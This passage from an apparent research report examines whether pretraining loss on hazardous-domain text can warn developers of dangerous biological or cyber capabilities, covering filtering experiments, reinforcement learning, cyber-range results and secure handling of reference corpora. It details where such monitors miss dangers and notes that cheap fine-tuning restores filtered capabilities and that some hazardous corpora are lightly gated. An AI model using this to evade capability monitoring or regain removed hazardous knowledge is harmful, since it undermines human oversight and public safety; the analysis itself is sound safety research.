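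They measured loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that the models had not seen, and tested the models on two tasks. For mutation effects, they compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For contact prediction, they checked whether they could predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds from the model's internal activity. The table shows the results on viral proteins when they excluded all viruses from the training data.

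| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation ranking (Spearman) | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001, not significant | No material drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002, not significant | No material drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019, not significant | −1.6 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 |

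At the two largest model sizes, loss, contact prediction and mutation ranking all agree. At 150 million parameters, loss and contact prediction got worse, but mutation ranking did not detectably change. In the two smallest models, only loss changed. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats at any size.

The filtered models may also have become worse at predicting function, with the tests too coarse to show it, since there were only 31 laboratory datasets on viral proteins. Judging roughly from the reported p-values, the correlation could have dropped by up to about 0.05 at 150 million parameters, so the ranking may well have suffered. At 35 million, a drop of more than about 0.02 is unlikely, so that model became slightly worse at predicting viral proteins while its correlation with the laboratory data barely changed. Small models had little of this ability to lose, because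 most of it appears only in larger models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by only 0.071 for the filtered one.

The gap of 0.006 nats in the smallest model could be due to chance variation between training runs. It is highly significant across proteins, but the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and exclusion. In the language models mentioned earlier, losses from identical training runs had a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. The gaps in the larger models are much too big to be explained by this variation.

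Maiwald and colleagues also measured loss during training, and their results are the nearest published equivalent to a monitor's readings. At 650 million parameters, the gap in viral loss between the unfiltered model and the one with the widest exclusion was 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps. It grew at every snapshot and reached 0.147 nats after 150,000 steps. Over the last third of training, viral loss fell by 0.037 nats in the unfiltered model and 0.010 in the filtered one. A developer would watch for this kind of excess, here 0.027 nats. The researchers report only loss for these snapshots, so readers can't tell how far the change in loss preceded changes in mutation ranking or contact prediction.

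The choice of sequences mattered much more than the number. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest exclusion raised viral loss by 0.102 nats, and the widest, which removed 42 times as many sequences, raised it by 0.161. Most of the damage was in one group of viruses, as this table for the exclusion of all viruses shows:

| Held-out proteins | Number | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the total rise |
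|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of complex organisms | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Viruses that infect humans, not on official control lists | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Listed pathogens of concern, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The group with the large rise consists mainly of Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best, so its loss had the most room to rise. In the mutation results, Retroviridae supplied six of the 31 datasets but about half of the total drop in correlation, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any drop. On nine datasets from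 the influenza family, the correlation changed by only −0.018.

The average loss over all viral proteins therefore mostly reflected the loss on retroviruses, and it changed little with how well the model had learned influenza or the listed pathogens. A corpus of virology papers could easily be skewed in the same way, because researchers publish far more on some viruses than on others. A developer could report the loss for each virus family separately or give every family equal weight in the average, but either approach would need enough documents on each family.

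Removing some families also had little effect on the loss for families that stayed in the training data. This is encouraging for proposals to restrict data on the most dangerous pathogens, but it also means a reference corpus on one family would give little warning about another. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even for a model with 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues do not translate any of their measures into a level of biological risk, and they note that no benchmark yet exists for this.

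### Knowledge that arrives all at once

In the filtering experiments, the gap in loss grew gradually with model size. A developer could extrapolate such a trend, but models acquire some knowledge abruptly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and counted how many facts the models memorised. When biographies made up 25% of the text or less, models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts, and accuracy began to climb only when the share exceeded 30%. For models with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. With the share held constant, accuracy also jumped once the models passed a certain size.

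Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. The researchers trained a small model on data that was 20% biographies until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still memorized almost nothing from them.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training puts it where it lowers the total loss most. In simplified form, let $r$ be the biographies' share of the text, and let $v$ be the reduction in their loss from one more unit of capacity. Suppose that the removable loss on web text is $AM^{-\alpha}$ for a model of capacity $M$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The next unit of capacity goes to the biographies only if

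$$r\,v > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Once it drops below the left-hand side, memorising biographies becomes the better use of capacity. The model then goes from learning almost none of them to learning most. The critical share falls with model size as a power law, which Gu and colleagues confirmed for both the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia. They also found a similar jump for the skill of calculating the slope of a line between two points.

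The important result for monitoring is that validation loss jumped too, so there was little progress that accuracy failed to show. A developer who fitted an expected curve to small models would predict that the large model learns almost nothing about a rare subject, and the large model's own loss would be the first sign of trouble. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give little or no indication of how larger ones will do on a small domain.

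These jumps occurred between separately trained models, so they do not show that loss would drop sharply within a single run. A run could still cross the threshold partway through if the developer changed the mixture. Developers often give specialist text a larger share near the end of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did for the last 50 billion tokens. Paraphrasing could have the same effect. Gu and colleagues got models to memorise many more facts by adding compact rewordings that made each fact appear more often. A developer who adds machine-written summaries of scientific papers might therefore bring rare facts above the threshold without adding new sources.

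The gradual trends and the sudden jumps may well be compatible. A broad field contains many facts, some common and some rare. If each has its own threshold for being learned, the average loss can fall smoothly while the model learns individual facts abruptly. A dangerous procedure that only a few documents describe could behave like one of those facts, and the loss on a general virology corpus would then give almost no warning that the model was about to learn it.

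### What the stand-ins leave untested

The experiments show that training on text from a field lowers the loss on that field's text and, in large enough models, improves performance in the field. For medicine and viral proteins, researchers have measured both effects in the same models. For weapons-related subjects, each study has measured only one of them. Roland and colleagues measured loss, while the two studies that used WMDP tested performance without measuring loss on hazardous text.

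Narrowing this gap would take little work, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. Anyone with a suitable set of virology papers and a control domain could measure the models' loss on both and compare it with their WMDP scores. That would show whether loss and hazardous knowledge vary together in models of one size. To find the lead time, researchers would have to measure both at regular checkpoints during training, which none of these studies reports doing.

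Filtering also removes a subject's vocabulary, style and facts all at once. A model that has never read a virology paper will predict virology papers badly for all three reasons, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the effect of facts from the other two by keeping the papers but scrambling their facts, such as by swapping the names of proteins between sentences. A model trained on the scrambled papers would still learn the vocabulary and style. If its loss on real papers were nearly as low as that of a model trained on the originals, most of the signal in hazardous-domain loss would come from vocabulary and style.

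Medicine is also an unusually favourable subject because textbooks and web pages cover it thoroughly and exams test much the same facts. A model that predicts medical text well has therefore already been trained on many of the answers. Weapons work depends more on practical know-how that papers leave out, so loss on virology papers may be a poorer guide to weapons capability.

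## Capabilities that pretraining loss does not show

Hazardous-domain loss can fail to capture practical know-how, among other things. Monitoring it can miss a harmful ability that a model gains while the loss stays where the developer expected, or raise a false alarm when the loss falls and no harmful ability follows. Researchers have found signs of both errors. The missed dangers are harder to deal with because many arise after pretraining has ended.

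### Knowledge that the probabilities hide

Evo 2 is a genome model, which predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. To make it less useful for causing harm, its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gave. Its evaluation, BioRiskEval, measures perplexity on about 10 million viral sequences from human hosts, and tests whether a model can predict how mutations affect a virus and how lethal different strains of influenza A are to mice.

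Researchers usually predict a mutation's effect from the probability a model assigns to the mutated sequence, and loss is calculated from the same probabilities. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 did little better than chance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.034 between its rankings and laboratory measurements. Wei and colleagues then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a prediction. On mutations they had not used for fitting, the correlation was 0.159, about as high as that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Another probe predicted the lethality of influenza strains with a Pearson correlation of 0.46. Evo 2 received no further training in either case, so a developer who looked only at its probabilities would have underestimated how well someone could use it to make these predictions.

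Some of this accuracy came from the labelled examples used to fit the probes. Wei and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 3.1, a language model that they say was not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53% higher for mutations and 77% higher for lethality, which puts Llama's at about 0.10 and 0.26. The probes could therefore reach more than half of each correlation without a genome model. Evo 2's 0.46 for lethality also comes from its best-performing layer, and picking the best of many results tends to overstate accuracy. Wei and colleagues call the mutation results modest and do not claim that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

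Excluding data also gives less protection once other people can retrain the model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this on Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Training on 110 viral sequences partly restored the capabilities that filtering had removed, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the research organisation GovAI. Maiwald and colleagues found similar results in protein models. Loss on viral sequences would probably fall during such retraining, but a developer who has released a model's parameters cannot measure the loss of copies that other people retrain.

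A developer could fit probes at each checkpoint and track their accuracy alongside the loss. Fitting them would require labelled data on dangerous traits, which may be more sensitive than the papers in a reference corpus.

### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. This doesn't train the model to predict scientific papers, so its loss on a virology corpus may not fall even as it gets better at solving virology problems.

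*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which only some of the training examples include step-by-step reasoning. If the share $p$ of these examples is below one-third, the task is hard to learn from pretraining alone. The paper proves that a few rounds of reinforcement learning then bring the model to perfect accuracy, and that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$.

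An invented example shows why so few rounds are enough. Suppose a model's answers are always right when it reasons in steps and right half the time when it guesses, and that it reasons in 1% of its answers. If each round keeps only the correct answers and trains the model to imitate them, the odds of a reasoned answer double each time:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 2^n \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The share of reasoned answers rose from 1% to 56% after seven rounds and to 91% after ten. These rounds added no new text about the subject. The model already had the ability, but used it too rarely to affect its average loss on ordinary text.

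*The Coverage Principle* (2025) cites five studies in which starting from a better next-token predictor did not ensure better results after further training. It also cites evidence that a model's success rate over many attempts at each problem is a good guide to its performance after reinforcement learning. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^N$. With 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of solving a problem, while a model that succeeds once in 100,000 has a 1% chance. Both would score about zero on an ordinary test and might have almost the same loss, but only the first would often produce a success that reinforcement learning could build on.

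Pretraining loss can nevertheless predict later performance very well when everything else stays fixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in chess moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with one best move. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with lower loss on held-out games solved more puzzles. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the compute for reinforcement learning increased. Loss predicted these final scores better than it predicted scores after fine-tuning alone.

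A comparison of 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in mathematics. These results are encouraging for the proposed monitor because they suggest that loss on a raw checkpoint helps predict what the finished model will be able to do.

However, their formula also shows how a loss threshold can go out of date. In simplified form, the share of puzzles solved is

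$$R = f(L) + g \log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $f$ is a fitted curve, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose $f(L)$ is 40% and $g$ is 8 percentage points. With a hundred times the reference compute, the same pretrained model would solve 56% of the puzzles. A developer who had set the alarm at the loss that used to correspond to 50% would get no warning.

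The correlation therefore holds for a given budget and method of reinforcement learning, and a developer who changes either has to recalibrate. The chess experiment was also unusually simple, since the pretraining data, the text used to measure loss and the final test all came from the same game. It had no control domain, so it doesn't show whether loss on a particular subject predicts more than general progress does.

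The hardest puzzles are the nearest equivalent to dangerous tasks that a model almost never completes. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on these puzzles sometimes raised the correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also made wrong moves more likely, so its effect on any one hard puzzle was difficult to predict.

### More time, tools and documents

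A model can also become more capable without any change to its parameters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The same models got further when AISI let them generate more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Loss on a fixed text depends only on the parameters, so it would be the same however many tokens a model was allowed to generate during an attack.

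Tools also give a model capabilities that pretraining loss does not show. A model that can run programs can test and correct its code, and a model with a search tool can use facts that it would predict badly from memory, as with the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

A developer could measure part of this effect with loss. If $L(x)$ is the loss on a paper $x$, and $L(x \mid d)$ is the loss on the same paper when a related document $d$ comes before it in the prompt, then

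$$L(x) - L(x \mid d)$$

measures how much the document helps. A model with a high loss by itself and a much lower loss with the document would be able to make up for some of its missing knowledge by searching. Some of the fall would come from copying names and phrases, so a control domain would be needed here too. The calculation would still say little about whether a model can pursue a plan for many hours, which matters a great deal in cyberattacks.

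### The jump on the UK's hardest cyber range

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a large change between generations of OpenAI's models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. It took AISI five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who gives these results:

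| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer, so an earlier warning would have been useful.

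Other tests show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult group. Solving a whole cyber range requires a long series of successes, so a pass-or-fail result can hide steady improvement at each step, as with the ten-token answers discussed earlier. A continuous measure might have shown some of that improvement in advance.

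No loss series for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether hazardous-domain loss would have given a warning. OpenAI could find out by scoring saved checkpoints of both models on a corpus of exploit-development text and a control corpus of ordinary program code. If loss had already fallen much more on the exploit text than on the control corpus during GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the measure would have given a warning. If the two models had similar losses at the end of pretraining, the improvement must have come mostly from later training or from something else that the corpus does not capture.

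Both losses may also have fallen together. AISI regards cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In that case, loss on exploit text would fall about as much as its relation to ordinary code predicts, and the excess would stay near zero while the model became dangerous. Subtracting the control domain prevents false alarms from general progress, but it also hides any danger that general progress creates. A fixed limit on exploit-text loss would avoid this problem but still miss gains in autonomy, since there is no obvious text for measuring whether a model can recover from its own mistakes ten hours into a task.

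### From text to the laboratory

False alarms are easiest to find in biology, where a model can be good at predicting sequences or text without being very useful in practice. Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on influenza sequences, and its perplexity on them fell sharply, but the best correlation between the probes' predictions and lethality in mice rose by only about 5%. They conclude that perplexity may be a poor proxy for this kind of knowledge. In a separate experiment, they scored mutations by probability, and further training on viral sequences raised the correlation for mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. The value of loss as a warning thus depended on which ability they tested, even within one genome model.

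The best evidence on how much language models help in practice is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but were not taught the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in. The trial mainly measured how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

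Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. In the cell-growing task, however, 68.8% of those with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

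The models had been chosen for their strong scores on biology tests, and leading models were already outperforming experts on some such tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models also often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn things from watching a technique that they don't learn from text.

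The trial does not rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. The trial shows that a high test score, which is a more direct measure than loss, can overstate how much a novice gains in the laboratory. It can't show directly that a loss alarm would have been false, because nobody measured the models' loss on virology papers.

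How much a model appears to help also depends on the task being tested. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the trial with a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. If 20% of people could write such a plan with the internet alone, about 54% could with the model. Writing a plan is still far from completing the experiment. CSIS argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it removes an obstacle for a particular person or group, so the same model can matter little to a novice and a lot to a well-equipped laboratory. A given value of hazardous-domain loss therefore cannot indicate the same level of danger for both.

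A model that has hazardous knowledge may still refuse to share it. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and found only weak to moderate associations between a model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to extract harmful answers, and how usable those answers were when it did comply. Low loss on hazardous-domain text could therefore overstate the risk from a well-protected public service. The loss would be more relevant if someone stole the model's parameters, because the thief could try to remove the safeguards.

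### When an alarm only has to prompt tests

A defender of the measure can reply that an alarm only has to prompt fuller tests, which can show whether it was false. It doesn't have to estimate the risk. Developers do sometimes act before they have a firm estimate. OpenAI scaled up work on safeguards and security while it was still testing its forthcoming Astra model, because preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out what it classes as "Critical" cyber capability. That decision was based on capability tests rather than loss, but the same reasoning would apply.

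Follow-up tests deal well with false alarms if they are affordable and informative. They can be both in cybersecurity, where a run on an existing cyber range can check an alarm in a day or two for a few hundred dollars. In biology, the fuller test might be an eight-week trial with too few successes to settle the question. A developer would more likely rely on exams and written plans, which can leave the practical risk as uncertain as before.

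When the alarm misses a dangerous model, it prompts no tests of that model. Suppose 100 models become dangerous, half through pretraining and half through later training. If the alarm catches 90% of the first half and none of the second, it catches 45 and misses 55. A developer who also tests every model on a fixed schedule might still find the 55, and the alarm would prompt earlier tests of the other 45. But a developer who tests only after an alarm, to save money, would leave the 55 untested.

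The reply therefore holds only if developers use alarms to add tests to a schedule, and don't treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to skip them. After pretraining, developers would need other triggers for testing, such as a large increase in reinforcement learning, access to new tools or a bigger token budget. A new checkpoint can be reason enough to test again. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had first tested, and became the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges then in use.

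Follow-up tests may also be run too early in training to reveal a hazard. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning gave limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints. A developer who responded to an early alarm by fine-tuning and testing the current checkpoint might find nothing, even if the same training would make the finished model dangerous. A negative result would apply only to that checkpoint, so the developer would have to test again later in the run.

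## Assembling hazardous reference text without spreading it

Measuring hazardous-domain loss requires assembling a reference corpus. The most direct test of dangerous knowledge would use an expert's selection of the most sensitive documents in a field, but an attacker could read those documents or fine-tune a freely available model on them. The 500 documents in the earlier worked example come to about 4 megabytes, small enough to email, and the retraining of Evo 2 showed that even a small collection can restore filtered capabilities.

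### How a corpus could do harm

A corpus can be dangerous even if every document in it is public, because collecting scattered facts saves an attacker time and expertise. Biosecurity researchers call the risk from spreading true information an information hazard. Rough collation already takes little effort. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter over 52,713 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), which left 2,361. They then had a language model score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent for dual-use content (research that could serve both good and harmful ends). The model flagged 232. Experts did not check the flags on a large scale, and scores on nine of the 17 criteria varied too much between runs to support even tentative conclusions. An expert's selection would contain far fewer irrelevant papers, so an attacker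 would have more reason to steal it.

The risk of theft grows with the number of copies. If each organisation that holds the corpus has a 1% chance a year of having it stolen (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 5% with one holder and 63% with 20.

The text can also leak into web crawls, the bulk copies of the internet that developers use to build training sets. Models trained on those crawls then learn the hazardous material, and their loss on the text is no longer a valid measurement. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

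Finally, the choice of documents shows which knowledge worries specialists. Publishing the titles, the topic headings or the loss on each named document reveals this choice even if the text itself is kept private.

### Questions close to the dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, faced the same dilemma with exam questions. WMDP, the multiple-choice test that two of the filtering studies used, stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The current version has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Instead of asking about the most dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues asked about three kinds of related knowledge:

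- precursors, which someone would have to learn before the dangerous part;
- neighbours, which are close to a sensitive topic without being part of it;
- components, such as one of the several parts that make up a cyberweapon.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more specialists review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls. It also judged some areas of dual-use biology too sensitive to list publicly, even as topics. The benchmark cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

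The team tested the approach with 122 biology questions it had withheld as too sensitive, giving them to two models before and after unlearning. Both times, each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. The public scores were 66% and 76% before unlearning and about 30% afterwards. The public questions therefore look like a reasonable stand-in. However, with only 122 questions, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and both sets came from the same writing process.

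Li and colleagues suggest that a high WMDP score could prompt a fuller evaluation, which is also the purpose of a loss alarm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models soon score close to the maximum on public benchmarks. Loss can keep falling after that point.

The WMDP team also assembled text for unlearning. For biology, they collected the published papers they had based the questions on, plus a set of general biology papers. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword and kept passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. They paired these with passages on ordinary computing. A loss monitor needs the same pairing of a reference corpus with a control domain.

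SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped build WMDP, releases the hazardous biology papers through a request form. Applicants give their names, institutions and collaborators, and agree not to pass the collection on. SecureBio asks them to email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours, so the vetting is probably light. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* listing shows about 24,500 entries in the biology collection and 1,000 in the cybersecurity one. The project's code page, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, also links to text archives and prints the password beside the links, so the password keeps out automated crawlers but not people.

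Li and colleagues think models have probably already trained on many of these papers, so a developer would have to remove them from the training data or start again with newer ones before measuring loss.

### Does proxy text work for loss?

The result with the 122 questions does not show that proxy text would work for measuring loss. A question isolates one fact, but a paper on a neighbouring topic shares most of its vocabulary and style with a sensitive paper, so loss on both would fall even if the model had learned nothing about the dangerous part.

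Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe how fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans lowered its perplexity on other such viruses that it had not seen. The fine-tuned model also got better at predicting which variants of one virus would escape immunity. Training on related material can therefore lower the loss on withheld material. But Maiwald and colleagues found little carry-over between virus families, so the proxy probably has to be close to the sensitive topic.

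To test a proxy corpus, someone with permission to hold the sensitive text could score perhaps 20 models on both corpora and compare the excess falls in loss. If the two measures had a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would account for 81% of the variation in the sensitive measure and could replace it in routine monitoring, but at 0.5 it would account for only 25%.

### Could open papers be enough?

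It may be possible to assemble the reference text without using sensitive material. During pretraining a model learns mostly from public text, and Sharma and colleagues found that a fair amount of dual-use material is already public. Rathi and Radford used only published articles to detect the effect of filtering out medical text. A random sample from a broad field also avoids signalling which documents are dangerous, because nobody chose them for that reason.

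The main drawback of a random sample is dilution. If the flagged share held for all 2,361 screened preprints, the model would flag about 550, or 1% of the original 52,713. A random sample of 500 from the original set would contain about five flagged preprints. If the loss on those five fell by 0.4 nats and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 0.004 nats, well below the 0.011 detectable in the basic example. A random sample of 500 from the screened preprints would contain about 116 flagged ones, and the same fall would lower the average by 0.093 nats. The screening keywords came from published government lists and policies, so this sample would reveal little about what experts privately fear.

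Open papers still leave out much of the practical know-how, and they can't show whether a model has worked out something unpublished. Even so, screened open papers seem the sensible choice for a first trial. Using sensitive text would be worth the risk only if the comparison of excess falls showed that open text misses something important.

### Matching protection to danger

Anyone who has to hold sensitive text then has to decide how strictly to guard it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for data on pathogens. The level depends on how much training on the data would help a model gain dangerous capabilities.

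| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the levels below, which covers most biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses reach new hosts, survive or evade detection | Proof of identity, hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, secure research environment |
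| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, secure research environment with more checks |

The levels apply to newly created data such as sequences and laboratory measurements, so they do not cover prose or existing publications. The principle would work for text too, but a collection may need a higher level than any single document in it. Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this by proposing rules based on the quantity of data as well as its type.

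Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and say they would have to revise them if models could learn dangerous properties from ordinary sequences alone. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also considers it an open question how broad such controls must be. During a serious outbreak, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it. Documents about that pathogen could then spread into training data, and the developer would have to drop them from the reference corpus.

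The secure environments at the top two levels are called trusted research environments. Approved researchers bring their code to the data, run it on isolated computers, and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets researchers analyse English health records this way. These environments are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared one for small laboratories.

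Hazardous-domain loss suits this arrangement because only one number per checkpoint has to leave. But the arrangement is harder for an AI developer than for a health researcher, who brings in only a short program. The developer would have to bring in the model's parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets, with a new set for every checkpoint.

### How much a loss figure gives away

A single loss figure contains very little information. If the loss lies between 0 and 4 nats and the environment rounds it to the nearest 0.001, it has 4,000 possible values, or about 12 bits. A thousand checkpoints would release at most 12,000 bits. A model that predicts the 4-megabyte corpus at 0.72 bits per byte would need about 2.9 million more bits to reconstruct it, so the figures could supply at most about 0.4% of what it lacks.

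Publishing the loss on each of the 500 documents would remove this guarantee, because the figures could carry up to 6 million bits. The developer needs to look beyond the average to spot leaked documents, but the environment could calculate the median change internally and release only the median.

These limits matter if someone submits a model designed to extract the text. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that specially constructed predictions can reveal a dataset's hidden labels through the reported loss. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that adding noise to the loss does not by itself prevent this. Both papers concern labels rather than running text, and an ordinary checkpoint is not built for such an attack, but whoever holds the corpus should still round the results and limit how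 many they release. Rounding to 0.001 nats loses almost no useful precision when the smallest detectable excess is about 0.011.

### Keeping both the text and the model secret

*TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to test a private model on a private benchmark. In one, a third party that both sides trust receives the model and the benchmark. This is simple, but the third party can see both, and a thief could steal both by breaking into one place.

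The other is confidential computing, which runs the calculation in an enclave. This is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the cloud provider can't read it. Before sending anything, each side receives a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and checks that it matches the program they agreed on. The corpus holder then sends the text and the developer sends the parameters, both encrypted in transit. The enclave calculates the loss, releases it and shuts down. The signed fingerprint could also help show a regulator that the reported loss is genuine.

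Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private AILuminate safety benchmark prompts that no model had processed before. They put the extra computation at under 5%. They also note that many evaluators need direct access to a model's parameters for some tests, including audits of token probabilities, which are used to calculate loss.

The trial left important gaps in protection. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the fingerprint. The evaluators also could not inspect all of Gemini's code, so they had to trust that the hidden parts would not copy the prompts. They accepted this for a set of safety prompts, but someone holding weapons-related text might reasonably refuse.

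Model size is another obstacle. The trial used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a report by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues on a smaller trial in 2024, warns that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal information about a model.

That earlier trial used GPT-2, a small public model, and took 28 minutes from writing the test to receiving the result. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Repeating the process for 1,000 checkpoints would take about 467 hours. But a loss monitor runs the same program every time, so one approval could cover a whole training run.

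### Text that a government holds

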